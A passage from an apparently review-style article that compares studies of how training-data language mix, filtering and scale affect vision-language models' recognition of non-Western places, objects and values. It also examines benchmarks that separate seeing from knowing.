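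Training on English pairs first and translated data second does not have this benefit. After a final sixth of training on translated data, an English-trained model still scored three points lower on landmarks than a model trained only on translated data. By the time it caught up, it had lost its lead on ImageNet. English pairs are a subset of the translated data, so a model that starts on the translated data has already trained on them and the final English phase only changes the emphasis, whereas a model that starts on English pairs does not see most of the data until late in training.

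Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend pretraining on global data, followed by a short phase on English data. About 50,000 steps often suffice, a twelfth of the training needed for a new model. But this method keeps at most about two of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks, and the averages in the first table have margins of error of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Training on an equal mixture of global and English data keeps 4.5 of the 5.6 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. For a developer who cares about recognising landmarks outside the West, the mixture seems the better choice, though it requires training from scratch.

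### Translating captions before filtering

Nguyen and colleagues tested a different remedy: they kept the similarity filter but first translated all captions into English. As the audits showed, this lets through many more pairs from the non-English web. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on each selection, with 128 million examples per run. For each kind of caption, they chose the filter strictness that gave the best average over 38 tasks. The table gives the number of pairs in each selection and the resulting accuracy in percent. The GeoDE column shows the region where each model did worst.

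| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 | 28.3 | 66.6 |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |
| Same selection, translated afterwards | 25.6 | 30.4 | 66.8 |
| Translated first, then filtered | 25.6 | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| Both filtered selections together | 51.2 | 33.6 | 72.5 |

Accuracy fell on both tests when Nguyen and colleagues kept the ordinary selection of image-caption pairs and only replaced the captions with translations. The benefit came from filtering again after translation, which changed the set of pairs the model trained on.

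The gain does not seem to come from new pictures alone either. Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures selected after translation but replaced their captions with ones written by BLIP-2, a generative VLM. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 32.9% to 28.3%, and the worst-region score on GeoDE dropped from 70.9% to 69.6%. This suggests that what people wrote about the pictures matters too, although BLIP-2 had trained on few multilingual examples and may have described unfamiliar things badly.

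When both filters kept the top 30% of pairs, translating before filtering raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest regional gain. This comparison somewhat favors translation, because the ordinary filter works better when it keeps only 20%. With each filter at its best setting, the gain for the worst-performing region was 2.1 points. When OpenAI's CLIP replaced the team's usual filter, that gain was 1.2 points at the 30% setting.

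Africa gained the most and Europe the second most. The result for Africa is odd because African languages make up only a small part of the selected data, and Nguyen and colleagues had not expected it. Perhaps pictures from many countries teach a model that stoves and houses vary in appearance, which would help with African photographs even if few of the pictures are African, but the experiment did not test this. Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose in every income group.

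The gains persisted with longer training. With ten times as many training examples, the model trained on both selections together scored 45.6% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% for the model trained on data from the ordinary filter.

### The trade-off with Western benchmarks

More non-English data lowered ImageNet accuracy in Pouget et al.'s experiment but raised it in Nguyen et al.'s. Two design differences probably explain most of the discrepancy.

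Nguyen and colleagues were short of good English data. Their best English-only selection had 16 million pairs, so the model saw each one eight times. Translated captions added new material of similar quality. Pouget and colleagues had no such shortage, because WebLI probably contains billions of English pairs. Their training budget was fixed, so each non-English pair replaced an English one from which the model could still have learned about the contents of ImageNet.

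Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison on a billion pairs, after a similarity model trained on global data had removed about 60% of the data. Filtering reduced the loss on ImageNet from 2.1 points to 0.6. A pair with useless alt-text is a poor replacement for a good English one. But filtering also cut the gain on landmarks from 5.6 points to 2.5.

A Meta team examined the trade-off more systematically. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, trained models on web pairs in all languages without translating them or scoring them with another model. They compiled lists of words and titles for each language, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept pairs whose captions contained an entry from the list. To stop common entries from taking over, they kept a pair matching an entry that occurs $c$ times with probability

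$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{c}\right)$$

where $t$ is a threshold. With the threshold of 170,000 that Meta had earlier used for English, an entry with 1.7 million matches keeps a tenth of its pairs and a rare one keeps them all. Smaller languages need a lower threshold, since with the English one nearly everything would count as rare and their commonest words would dominate. Chuang and colleagues therefore set $t$ separately for each language, so that rare entries supply the same share of matches everywhere. In a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

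English made up about 44% of the resulting data. The table compares the ImageNet results of the three studies. For Pouget et al. and Nguyen et al., "all languages" refers to the translated captions.

| Experiment | Pairs processed, English only | Pairs processed, all languages | ImageNet, English only | ImageNet, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, small model | 0.13 billion | 0.13 billion | 28.3 | 32.9 |
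| Pouget and colleagues, small model | 10 billion | 10 billion | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues, small model | 13 billion | 13 billion | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| Chuang and colleagues, large model | 13 billion | 13 billion | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues, medium model | 13 billion | 29 billion | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Chuang and colleagues, large model | 13 billion | 29 billion | 80.4 | 81.3 |

When English data were plentiful and the training budget was fixed, adding other languages always lowered ImageNet accuracy. The drop was smaller for the large model. It disappeared only when Chuang and colleagues gave the large model 2.3 times as much training, which kept the number of English pairs the same as in the English-only run.

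They conclude that the trade-off results from insufficient scale. But they did not also give the English-only model 2.3 times as much training, which might have improved it too. Their results show that a developer who can train for longer can add data from the rest of the world without losing accuracy on ImageNet. With a fixed amount of training, a small loss remains.

The benefits again varied by benchmark. With the same 13 billion pairs, changing from English to all languages raised the large model's accuracy on landmarks from 52.8% to 65.8%, and longer training raised it to 69.0%. A model trained only on non-English pairs reached 68.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from non-English web data. On Dollar Street objects, accuracy was 37.2% with English, 37.2% with all languages and 37.9% after the longer training. The corresponding GeoDE scores were 93.4%, 94.3% and 93.4%.

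Chuang and colleagues suggest that GeoDE is saturated, which is plausible at a score of 93% but cannot explain the flat result on Dollar Street. A better explanation may be that landmarks have proper names, which people mostly write in the local language beside pictures of the place. Stoves and beds appear everywhere, and the tests label them in English. Adding captions from around the world can teach a model many new names without teaching it much about what counts as a stove in a poor home.

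### From one billion to 100 billion pairs

A developer could also collect more data in the same mixture. Wang and colleagues tested this with their 100 billion unfiltered pairs and with random samples of one billion and ten billion. They trained models of three sizes on up to 100 billion examples, which meant up to 100 passes through the smallest dataset. This separates the benefit of new pairs from that of longer training. The table gives the largest model's error rates in percent, so lower is better.

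| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| GeoDE objects | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

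Increasing the pretraining data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs had little effect on the Western benchmarks, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.9). Results on the cultural benchmarks improved significantly (p = 0.002). Country prediction improved by 2.6 to 5.4 points, while the other cultural tests improved by 1.3 points or less. The medium model's error rate on Dollar Street objects rose slightly, from 48.1% to 49.0%.

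Wang and colleagues also estimated whether longer training could make up for a smaller dataset. They fitted the formula

$$f(x)=\alpha x^{-c}+\varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the error rate after $x$ training examples, counting repeats, $c$ sets how fast the error falls, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain after unlimited training on the same dataset. For the country of a Dollar Street photograph, the largest model's estimated limit was 61.0% with one billion pairs, 56.4% with ten billion and 52.5% with 100 billion. Repeating a billion pairs forever would thus not be expected to match what one pass through 100 billion achieved. For GeoDE objects, the limits were nearly identical, between 3.3% and 3.5%. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that new pairs mainly teach rare things.

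The clearest gains were in low-resource languages. On Crossmodal-3600, the largest model matched a picture to its Telugu caption 3.6% of the time when trained on one billion image-text pairs, 26.9% with ten billion and 34.7% with 100 billion.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces disparities between groups. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did shrink the gap between the best and worst regions on GeoDE for all three model sizes, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. But the gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street hardly changed, averaging 30.9 points before and 30.5 after. It fell from 29.9 to 29.0 points for the small model and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the large one, and rose from 29.8 to 30.4 for the medium one.

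Training on ten times more data narrowed the Dollar Street gap by less than half a point on average, while changing the mixture, as Pouget and colleagues did, narrowed it by five points. The logarithmic relation found by Udandarao and colleagues would roughly predict the small effect of more data, since more of the same mixture should narrow a gap only where accuracy is near its ceiling, as it is on GeoDE but not on Dollar Street.

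### Similarity filtering and scarce languages

To measure the effect of filtering, Wang and colleagues compared three datasets, each with five billion English image-text pairs. They chose the first at random as a baseline, the second using CLIP, and the third using a classifier they had trained on raw web data. The table gives error rates for a medium-sized model after training on 30 billion examples.

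| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Team's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Landmarks | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 68.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| Dollar Street objects | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |

CLIP filtering improved results on ImageNet by less than half a point and lowered them on country prediction by about ten points. The baseline was also English, so this loss is in addition to any caused by English-only filtering. It supports the suspicion from the audits that similarity filters remove local material even within one language.

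The team's own filter did far worse on landmarks and countries, although its training data had not been limited to English, so CLIP's bias toward English is not the only problem. A filter that selects closely matched pictures and captions may favour plain descriptions ("a tower at night") over proper names, though Wang and colleagues did not examine which pairs their filter dropped. The same filter gave the lowest error rate on Dollar Street objects, for which a model needs only plain words.

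A rough comparison between two of their experiments shows the same trade-off that Pouget and colleagues found. After 30 billion examples, the model trained on random English pairs scored 75.7% on ImageNet and 27.5% on Dollar Street countries. A model of the same size trained on the unfiltered ten-billion dataset in all languages scored 69.1% and 36.1% after 33 billion examples. The datasets differ in size, so the exact differences in score mean little.

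The final experiment came closest to changing the data for particular places. Wang and colleagues repeated the pairs in seven low-resource languages until each language made up 1% of the data. They used the Swahili pairs about 22 times as often as before.

With the full 100 billion pairs, the average error in matching pictures and captions fell from 75.0% to 70.1% in these languages and rose only slightly in the others, from 45.4% to 45.8%. The benefits differed greatly between languages. The error in finding captions for pictures fell from 79.5% to 65.8% in Swahili and from 71.4% to 60.2% in Filipino, but stayed at about 63.5% in Hindi.

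Results on the cultural benchmarks were mixed. The error in naming the country of a GeoDE photograph fell by 4.5 points and the error on landmarks by 1.4, but the error on Dollar Street countries rose by 1.1. The error on African objects in GeoDE rose from 6.6% to 7.5%. The average over the cultural tests improved slightly with 100 billion pairs but worsened slightly with one billion and ten billion.

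A model can thus learn much more Swahili without getting better at recognising African objects. GeoDE is a weak test of this, because most of its African photographs come from countries where few people speak Swahili. Repeating pairs also adds no new pictures. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a language as a substitute for a region when choosing training data.

### What the location scores measure

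Country prediction shows the largest and most consistent gains in these studies. However, a model may identify a photograph's country from the vegetation, road signs or light without knowing anything about the people who live there.

Location scores also depend on how a model is trained. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on the same MetaCLIP data, some with both images and captions and others with images alone. The models trained with captions encoded location better, and they outperformed a seven-billion-parameter image-only model while using less compute. Results for image-only training also varied by method.

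This makes it risky to infer how varied a model's training pictures were from its location scores alone. It also fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who lost much of their gain when they kept the pictures but replaced the captions. It does not undermine the comparisons by Pouget and colleagues, who changed the data but kept the method fixed.

### The transfer to a generative model

All four studies trained contrastive models and tested them mainly on objects, landmarks, locations and captions. Of the four, only Wang and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to generative VLMs.

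In one experiment, researchers took medium-sized image encoders trained on one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs and built each into PaliGemma, a Google model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a language model. They trained each combination on 50 million examples, then fine-tuned it for about 40 tasks, such as captioning, reading charts and answering questions about photographs. With the encoder's weights frozen, the average scores were 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3, respectively. When the weights could change, the scores were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9.

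Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from more data. The encoder trained on ten billion examples did worse than the one trained on one billion both times, which suggests that chance alone moves these averages by about a point. On the MaRVL questions, the most culturally varied task in the set, the scores with a frozen encoder were 76.7, 76.2 and 76.6.

The test is a poor guide to cultural understanding. Most of its tasks do not require knowledge of any particular culture, and fine-tuning on each task could hide differences between the encoders. It also compared different amounts of data rather than different mixtures. It would be more informative to build one generative VLM around an English-only encoder and another around a translated one, then test both on a benchmark such as CulturalVQA. Pouget and colleagues list extending their work to generative models as future work.

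Chuang and colleagues tested their contrastive models on CVQA, a benchmark of cultural questions. Their best model, trained on all languages, answered 61.5% of the questions correctly in English and 57.4% in the local languages. SigLIP 2, whose training data were 90% English, scored 58.5% and 49.0%. The two models also differ in their data source, design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language mixture. Meta's own English-only model would have been a much closer comparison, but the team did not report its score on the English questions.

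## Tests that separate seeing from knowing

A model that answers wrongly about a picture of a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, may not recognise the instrument. It may recognise it but not know the fact in question, such as where people play it at weddings. Or it may know that fact when given the word "nadaswaram" but fail to use it when shown a picture. Most benchmarks count all three as the same error.

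The three failures point to different problems in training. A model that does not recognise the instrument has probably trained on too few pictures labelled with its name. A model that lacks the fact has trained on too little text about it. A model that has the fact but cannot retrieve it from a picture either never learned the connection or lost something when its developers joined the image encoder to the language model. Such a loss would contribute to the regional gap only if it were larger for some regions than for others.

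### Describing a thing and naming it

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CulturalBind, a set of 3,216 pictures of 1,090 cultural things, nearly 40% of them food and drink. GPT-5.2 wrote questions about each thing from its Wikipedia page. A model first describes the thing from its name alone, then answers factual questions that name it. It must also name the thing from a picture and answer factual questions that replace the name with a phrase such as "this wind instrument". The table gives scores out of 100 for five models.

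| Model | Describe it, given the name | Factual question, given the name | Name it, given a picture | Factual question, given a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine in ten of the items but named fewer than half from a picture. Larger models knew much more from text but recognised only slightly more from pictures. The larger of the two Qwen models scored 21 points higher than the smaller one on descriptions, but less than two points higher on naming.

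Comparing description with naming exaggerates the problem, because roughly describing a nadaswaram is easier than recalling the word. The factual questions make a fairer comparison. On these, GPT-5.2's score fell 27.5 points, from 67.7% to about 40%, when a picture replaced the name, and recognition failures are enough to explain the drop. If the model could answer only about things it had named correctly, and got 67.7% of those questions right, it would have scored about 30%. It scored higher, so it must have answered some questions correctly without knowing exactly what it was looking at.

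Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that knowledge from text and recognition from pictures are largely separate, because a model's ability to describe a thing hardly predicted whether it could name it. For GPT-5.2 the correlation was only 0.177. But this kind of correlation depends on how evenly the things divide into describable and not describable:

$$r=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average naming scores for things the model could and could not describe, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $p$ is the share it could describe. With $p=0.905$, the square root is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for an even split. With an even split, the same difference between the two groups would have given a correlation of about 0.30. That is still weak, but the correlations for the strongest models are low partly because the split is so uneven.

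CulturalBind therefore suggests that missing pictures, or missing links between pictures and names, matter more than missing text. It is a poor test of the regional gap because only 65 of its items come from Africa and 19 from North America.

### When a picture helps

BLEnD-Vis asks models to identify the place where people eat or use a particular thing. Tan and colleagues found that twelve models averaged 52.0% accuracy when the question named the thing and 69.8% when it showed a picture. The models answered both versions correctly for only 42.2% of the facts, which Tan and colleagues regard as a failure to connect text and images.

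GPT-4o, the best model in the test, answered 63.4% of the questions correctly in text form and got nearly all of those right with the picture too (60.8% of all questions). It answered another 31% correctly only with the picture.

Schneider and colleagues found the opposite with GIMMICK's questions about the origin of UNESCO practices. Models did best when given a practice's title and photographs together, and poorly with photographs alone. The names themselves may explain the difference. A title such as "Yuki-tsumugi", a Japanese silk technique, reveals its language, whereas "rice pudding" could come from almost anywhere. A text question can therefore be easier or harder than a picture question for reasons that have little to do with how well a model sees.

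Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on the text questions and tested them on the picture questions. Accuracy rose by 16 points on average, or by 8 points excluding PaliGemma2, which gained 40. The training and test questions covered different facts, so the training cannot have taught the models the answers. It must have either helped them use what they already knew or taught them the format. Training on pictures raised accuracy on the text questions by only 4 points.

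### Knowledge that pictures do not unlock

A direct test of the third kind of failure must include only subjects the model recognises. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues did this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024). They asked models to identify the subjects of pictures, then asked factual questions only about the subjects the models had identified, once with the picture and once with the name in the text. The models still did worse with the picture.

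Cohen and colleagues suspect that the order of processing is responsible. A language model processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. If information about the subject leaves the image tokens late in that sequence, too few layers remain to look up a fact about it, and the model can do little more than name it. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025), found a similar gap in models of many designs and sizes. They infer that the models never fully learn the connection, rather than losing it at some stage of training. Neither study was about culture, so they don't show whether the gap is greater for a Ghanaian subject than for a French one.

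In CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues tested whether a model that is taught to name a picture can then answer factual questions about it. They took 796 things that Gemma 3 12B had failed to name and adjusted the last layer of its language model until it named each picture correctly. It then answered 17.4% of the factual questions about those pictures correctly, compared with 43.1% across the whole benchmark when the questions contain the name. In a sample of 435 answers from before and after such edits, 370 did not change, 40 became correct and 25 became wrong. Teaching a model to name a picture evidently does not let it use the facts it can recall when given the name. But most of the editing methods change late layers, which may be too late to help on Cohen and colleagues' account, and training with more pictures from the start might work better.

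### Survey answers as text and as pictures

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about values instead of objects. It takes 224 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether having children is a duty towards society, and reduces each to two opposing answers. The model has to choose the answer closer to the average response in a given country. The answers are written out in one version of the test and represented by pictures in the other.

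Image generators made each pair of pictures by editing a shared scene, so that the two differ mainly in the detail being tested. Human reviewers rejected pairs with readable text, flags or other giveaways. In a separate check, the models had to match the pictures to the written answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover only the questions for which a model passed this check.

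| Model | Written answers | Pictures | Matching check | Written answers, check passed | Pictures, check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 70.2 | 90.6 | 79.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 66.6 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.7 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 72.7 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 72.8 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 59.8 | 83.7 | 68.6 | 60.5 |
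| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 | 59.3 |

Every model did worse with pictures, by 10.2 points on average. After correction for guessing, which alone would score 50%, the average score fell from 46% without pictures to 25% with them.

Misread pictures explain much of the loss for Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini but little of it for Mistral. Excluding questions where the model failed the matching check reduces the loss from 9.8 points to 5.0 for Gemini and from 5.6 to 2.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 12.9 to 11.2 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models also have trouble applying knowledge of a country to pictures they interpret correctly.

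That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the check supports. The check only requires the model to match two given answers to the pictures, which is easier than working out what the pictures stand for, as the main test requires. A model can also pass the check by luck half the time.

The models' average accuracy with pictures was 68.8% for the United States, 68.3% for Germany, 58.9% for India and 58.1% for Mexico. This gap could come entirely from differences in knowledge, since a model that knows less about Mexican opinions will do worse whether the options are text or pictures. To attribute the gap to the pictures, one would have to show that accuracy drops more for Mexico than for the United States when pictures replace text.

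### What joining the parts costs

Schneider and colleagues compared VLMs with the language models inside them on text-only questions. If the VLM does worse, some knowledge was lost or became harder to reach during joint training on images and text. In describing UNESCO practices from Asia and the Pacific, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 40.0 out of 100, while the language model Qwen2.5 72B scored 50.6. The difference was slight for small models, and there was hardly any on questions about where a practice comes from.

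The ten points are not a reliable measure of the loss. Qwen2.5 is a newer generation than the Qwen2 series to which Qwen2-VL belongs, so the language model may have been better from the start. The grader gave full marks only to complete descriptions, and training on short answers about pictures may have taught the VLM to answer briefly.

Even so, the comparison weakens the assumption that a VLM retains all of its language model's knowledge. A developer could collect plenty of text about Asian crafts and lose part of the benefit during joint training. This would widen the regional gap if joint training erased more knowledge about countries like Senegal than about countries like Italy, but the published example covers only one region.

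### Supplying the missing information

Another way to locate a failure is to give the model the information it seems to lack and see whether its answers improve. When Schneider and colleagues told models which country the practice in a GIMMICK photograph came from, accuracy on open questions rose by around 50% for most regions. It nearly doubled for sub-Saharan Africa, where it had been lowest, with a 97.5% increase for the 78-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5. Naming only the world region helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

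Telling a model which country a picture is from gives it no facts about rituals or crafts. If this hint doubles the model's score, the model must already have had some of the answers, which suggests that it failed to recognise where the picture was from. That makes a shortage of pictures in the training data a more likely cause than a shortage of text. But the hint also makes guessing easier, because a model that does not recognise a Kenyan garment can name the best-known one once it is told that the picture is from Kenya.

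The hint does not close the gap either. If the largest open-weight models' score rose by half for the West, from 24.0% to 36.0%, and doubled for sub-Saharan Africa, from 9.3% to 18.6%, the gap would grow from 15 to 17 percentage points.

*CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows a particular thing. It supplies the model with a description instead of a country. The pictures come from MaRVL and a follow-up collection in the same five languages. When the right answer is no, the thing in the question looks or works much like the one in the picture. For example, a picture of a thavil, a South Indian drum, might come with a question about a tambourine.

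Without help, most models did far worse than on a similar test with everyday objects. On a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 82.2 to 62.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.5 to 79.3. GPT-4o scored about 89 on both tests, but they only ask models to confirm a name, which is much easier than producing one. Two years later, GPT-5.2 could not name most of the things in CulturalBind.

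Nikandrou and colleagues then gave the open-weight models the Wikipedia summary of the thing in the question, a picture of it, or both. With the summary, every model answered yes more often, and most scored lower than without it. Models usually scored higher with a picture than with the summary, but only two of the seven that could take both improved on their unaided score.

To check whether a long prompt confuses models regardless of its content, the team replaced the similar things with unrelated ones, for example by pairing a question about an animal with a picture of a drink. The summary then helped most models or hurt them only slightly. They could use the text to tell a drink from an animal, but not a thavil from a tambourine. The summary hurt three models, including Llama 3.2, about as much as before, so the longer prompt itself probably harmed them.

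The descriptions were informative enough for people. The team recruited 36 participants for each form of help, most of whom had never heard of the things. They scored 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. Missing text cannot be the whole problem for these models, because they failed even when given the text. The models had at most 11 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

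Differences in web data also explain the scores by language poorly. Models did reasonably well on concepts from Swahili and Turkish speakers and worse on those from Chinese speakers, although the web has far more Chinese text than Swahili.

Asking a model to look more carefully does not reliably help either. Liu and colleagues had models answer CultureVerse's recognition questions directly, then again after describing the picture in detail and weighing the options. In most cases the description significantly lowered accuracy, because models described details that were not there and then reasoned from them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models associate a kind of picture with a name without understanding the picture's parts.

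*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* reports a different pattern for questions about what people in a scene think or feel. Step-by-step prompting clearly helped older models but barely changed the scores of newer ones. Naming a dish depends on details that a model can misdescribe in its intermediate steps, whereas a question about feelings depends more on inference. The researchers also warn that models may have chosen the kindest-sounding answer instead of using the picture.

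### Misleading cues

If a cue to the right country helps a model, a misleading cue should hurt it. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues tested this in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) by adding foreign flags and landmarks to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. In the simple version, they pasted a flag into one corner or a landmark into another, each no more than a fifth of the picture's width or height. In the other version, an image generator worked the cue into the scene. The model had to name the item and its country of origin.

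All 14 model configurations lost accuracy. In the simple version, a flag lowered it by up to 18.4% and a landmark by up to 6.9%. Generated scenes lowered accuracy about twice as much on average as pasted ones (17.3% against 8.4%). Accuracy fell much more when models had to identify the country than when they had to name the item. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not significantly reduce the loss. In one example, Gemini identified a garment as West or Central African from its sleeves and embroidery, then chose the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag.

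Irawan and colleagues examined how this happens inside Qwen3-VL 30B. For each token in a prompt, the model assigns weights, called attention, to the other tokens, including those that represent patches of the image. In a picture of the Philippine dish adobo with a Brazilian flag, the flag received much more attention than the food. Most of the attention to the image came from a few parts of the prompt, including words about geography. Removing those parts moved attention back to the dish and raised accuracy, which is better evidence of the cause than the attention pattern alone. But in one case, changing the prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one.

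Following the flag is not absurd, since a flag beside a dish on a web page usually does indicate where the dish is from. Suppose the dish itself provides evidence of strength $e$ for its true country over the flag's country, and the flag provides evidence of strength $f$ the other way. The model switches to the flag's country when

$$f > e$$

The same flag will therefore change a model's answer only if the model recognises the item weakly. This fits two of the results. Models with lower accuracy were more likely to name the flag's or landmark's country when they were wrong (a correlation of −0.76 between the two measures). GPT-5's accuracy also fell most in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East and North Africa, which would follow if it recognised things from there less securely. However, Irawan and colleagues measured each fall relative to the original score, so a region with a low starting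 score shows a large fall even if it loses few points.

Performance on Southeast Asia held up fairly well. The researchers suggest that recent community efforts to collect data from the region may be the reason, but they do not know whether OpenAI trained on those collections.

When a wrong answer matched neither the flag nor the landmark, GPT-5 named India, China and Japan most often, and India and China were among the three most common such answers for every other model. Kadiyala and colleagues found a similar pattern with India in unaltered photographs. Irawan and colleagues also attribute the pattern to an abundance of training pictures, but did not count them.

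Unedited pictures can mislead models in the same way. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of fire from Western festivals, non-Western traditions and emergencies, and asked them to classify each scene and explain the answer. The models identified well-known Western festivals correctly, but often gave only vague labels to less familiar traditions and sometimes mistook an emergency for a celebration.

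## Attempts to narrow the gap after pretraining

Developers can try to narrow the regional gap without pretraining a model again, either by training it further on cultural material or by giving it text to consult when it answers. If a modest amount of material about neglected cultures closes the gap, a shortage of that material probably helped to create it. But this inference fails if the model improved for another reason, such as practising the test's format or training on the same things that appear in the test.

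### Fine-tuning on CultureVerse

Liu and colleagues built CultureVerse partly for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on four GPUs, with one pass through the 196,673 training questions, and called the results CultureVLM. The table gives accuracy in percent on the CultureVerse test before and after fine-tuning.

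| Model | Americas, before | Americas, after | Africa, before | Africa, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 63.3 | 91.9 | 55.6 | 91.7 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 57.5 | 93.1 | 49.8 | 92.7 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-Vision 4B | 67.8 | 90.9 | 60.6 | 90.8 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 80.9 | 93.1 | 74.6 | 92.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, both in percentage points and in relative error. LLaVA-1.5 7B made 1.21 times as many errors on Africa as on the Americas before fine-tuning, and 1.03 times as many afterwards. On two ordinary tests, one of school science and one of reading text in pictures, every fine-tuned model stayed within a point of its original score.

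But all four models also scored above GPT-4o's 88.7% on Africa. A seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 is unlikely to know more about Africa than GPT-4o, so part of the gain is probably specific to this test. The training set covers every concept in the test, using the four Google pictures of each concept that the test leaves out. A model therefore trained on four pictures labelled "Pha That Luang" and then had to name the monument in a fifth. This shows that a model can learn to recognise a monument from a few pictures, but not that it would recognise one it had never trained on.

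Memorised names cannot fully explain the results either. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with 75%, 50%, 20% and 5% of the data, accuracy fell only slightly. The 5% subset had about 9,800 questions. The full set has about ten questions per concept, so a random 5% would leave out roughly 60% of the concepts. If the subset was random, the model must have done well on many concepts it had not trained on.

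In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the questions about one continent at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives the model's accuracy in naming what a picture shows, which was 51.2% overall before fine-tuning.

| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
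| Asia | 75.8 | 88.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Europe | 77.6 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Americas | 75.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 76.1 |
| Oceania | 64.1 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 84.0 |

Training on the tested continent always helped most. Excluding the Oceania model, training on a different continent still raised accuracy to about 74% on average, compared with 87% for training on the tested continent. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore required no data about the tested continent.

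Liu and colleagues attribute this transfer to links between cultures, which is plausible for cases such as mosques in Turkey and Senegal but cannot explain the results for Oceania. Training only on questions about Oceania raised LLaVA's overall accuracy on questions about history, use and significance from 48.1% to 73.8%, and a model does not learn Senegalese history from questions that are mostly about Australia and New Zealand. LLaVA must have become better at answering this kind of question, perhaps by making better use of information it had already learned or by picking up patterns in the wrong answer options written by GPT-4o.

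The same model scored one to two points lower on Africa than on the Americas in each of the three question types. LLaVA's original gap was 7.7 points, so most of it closed without training on data from either continent. At least for this model, the gap on CultureVerse was a poor measure of its knowledge of Africa, and closing it is weak evidence that African data had been missing.

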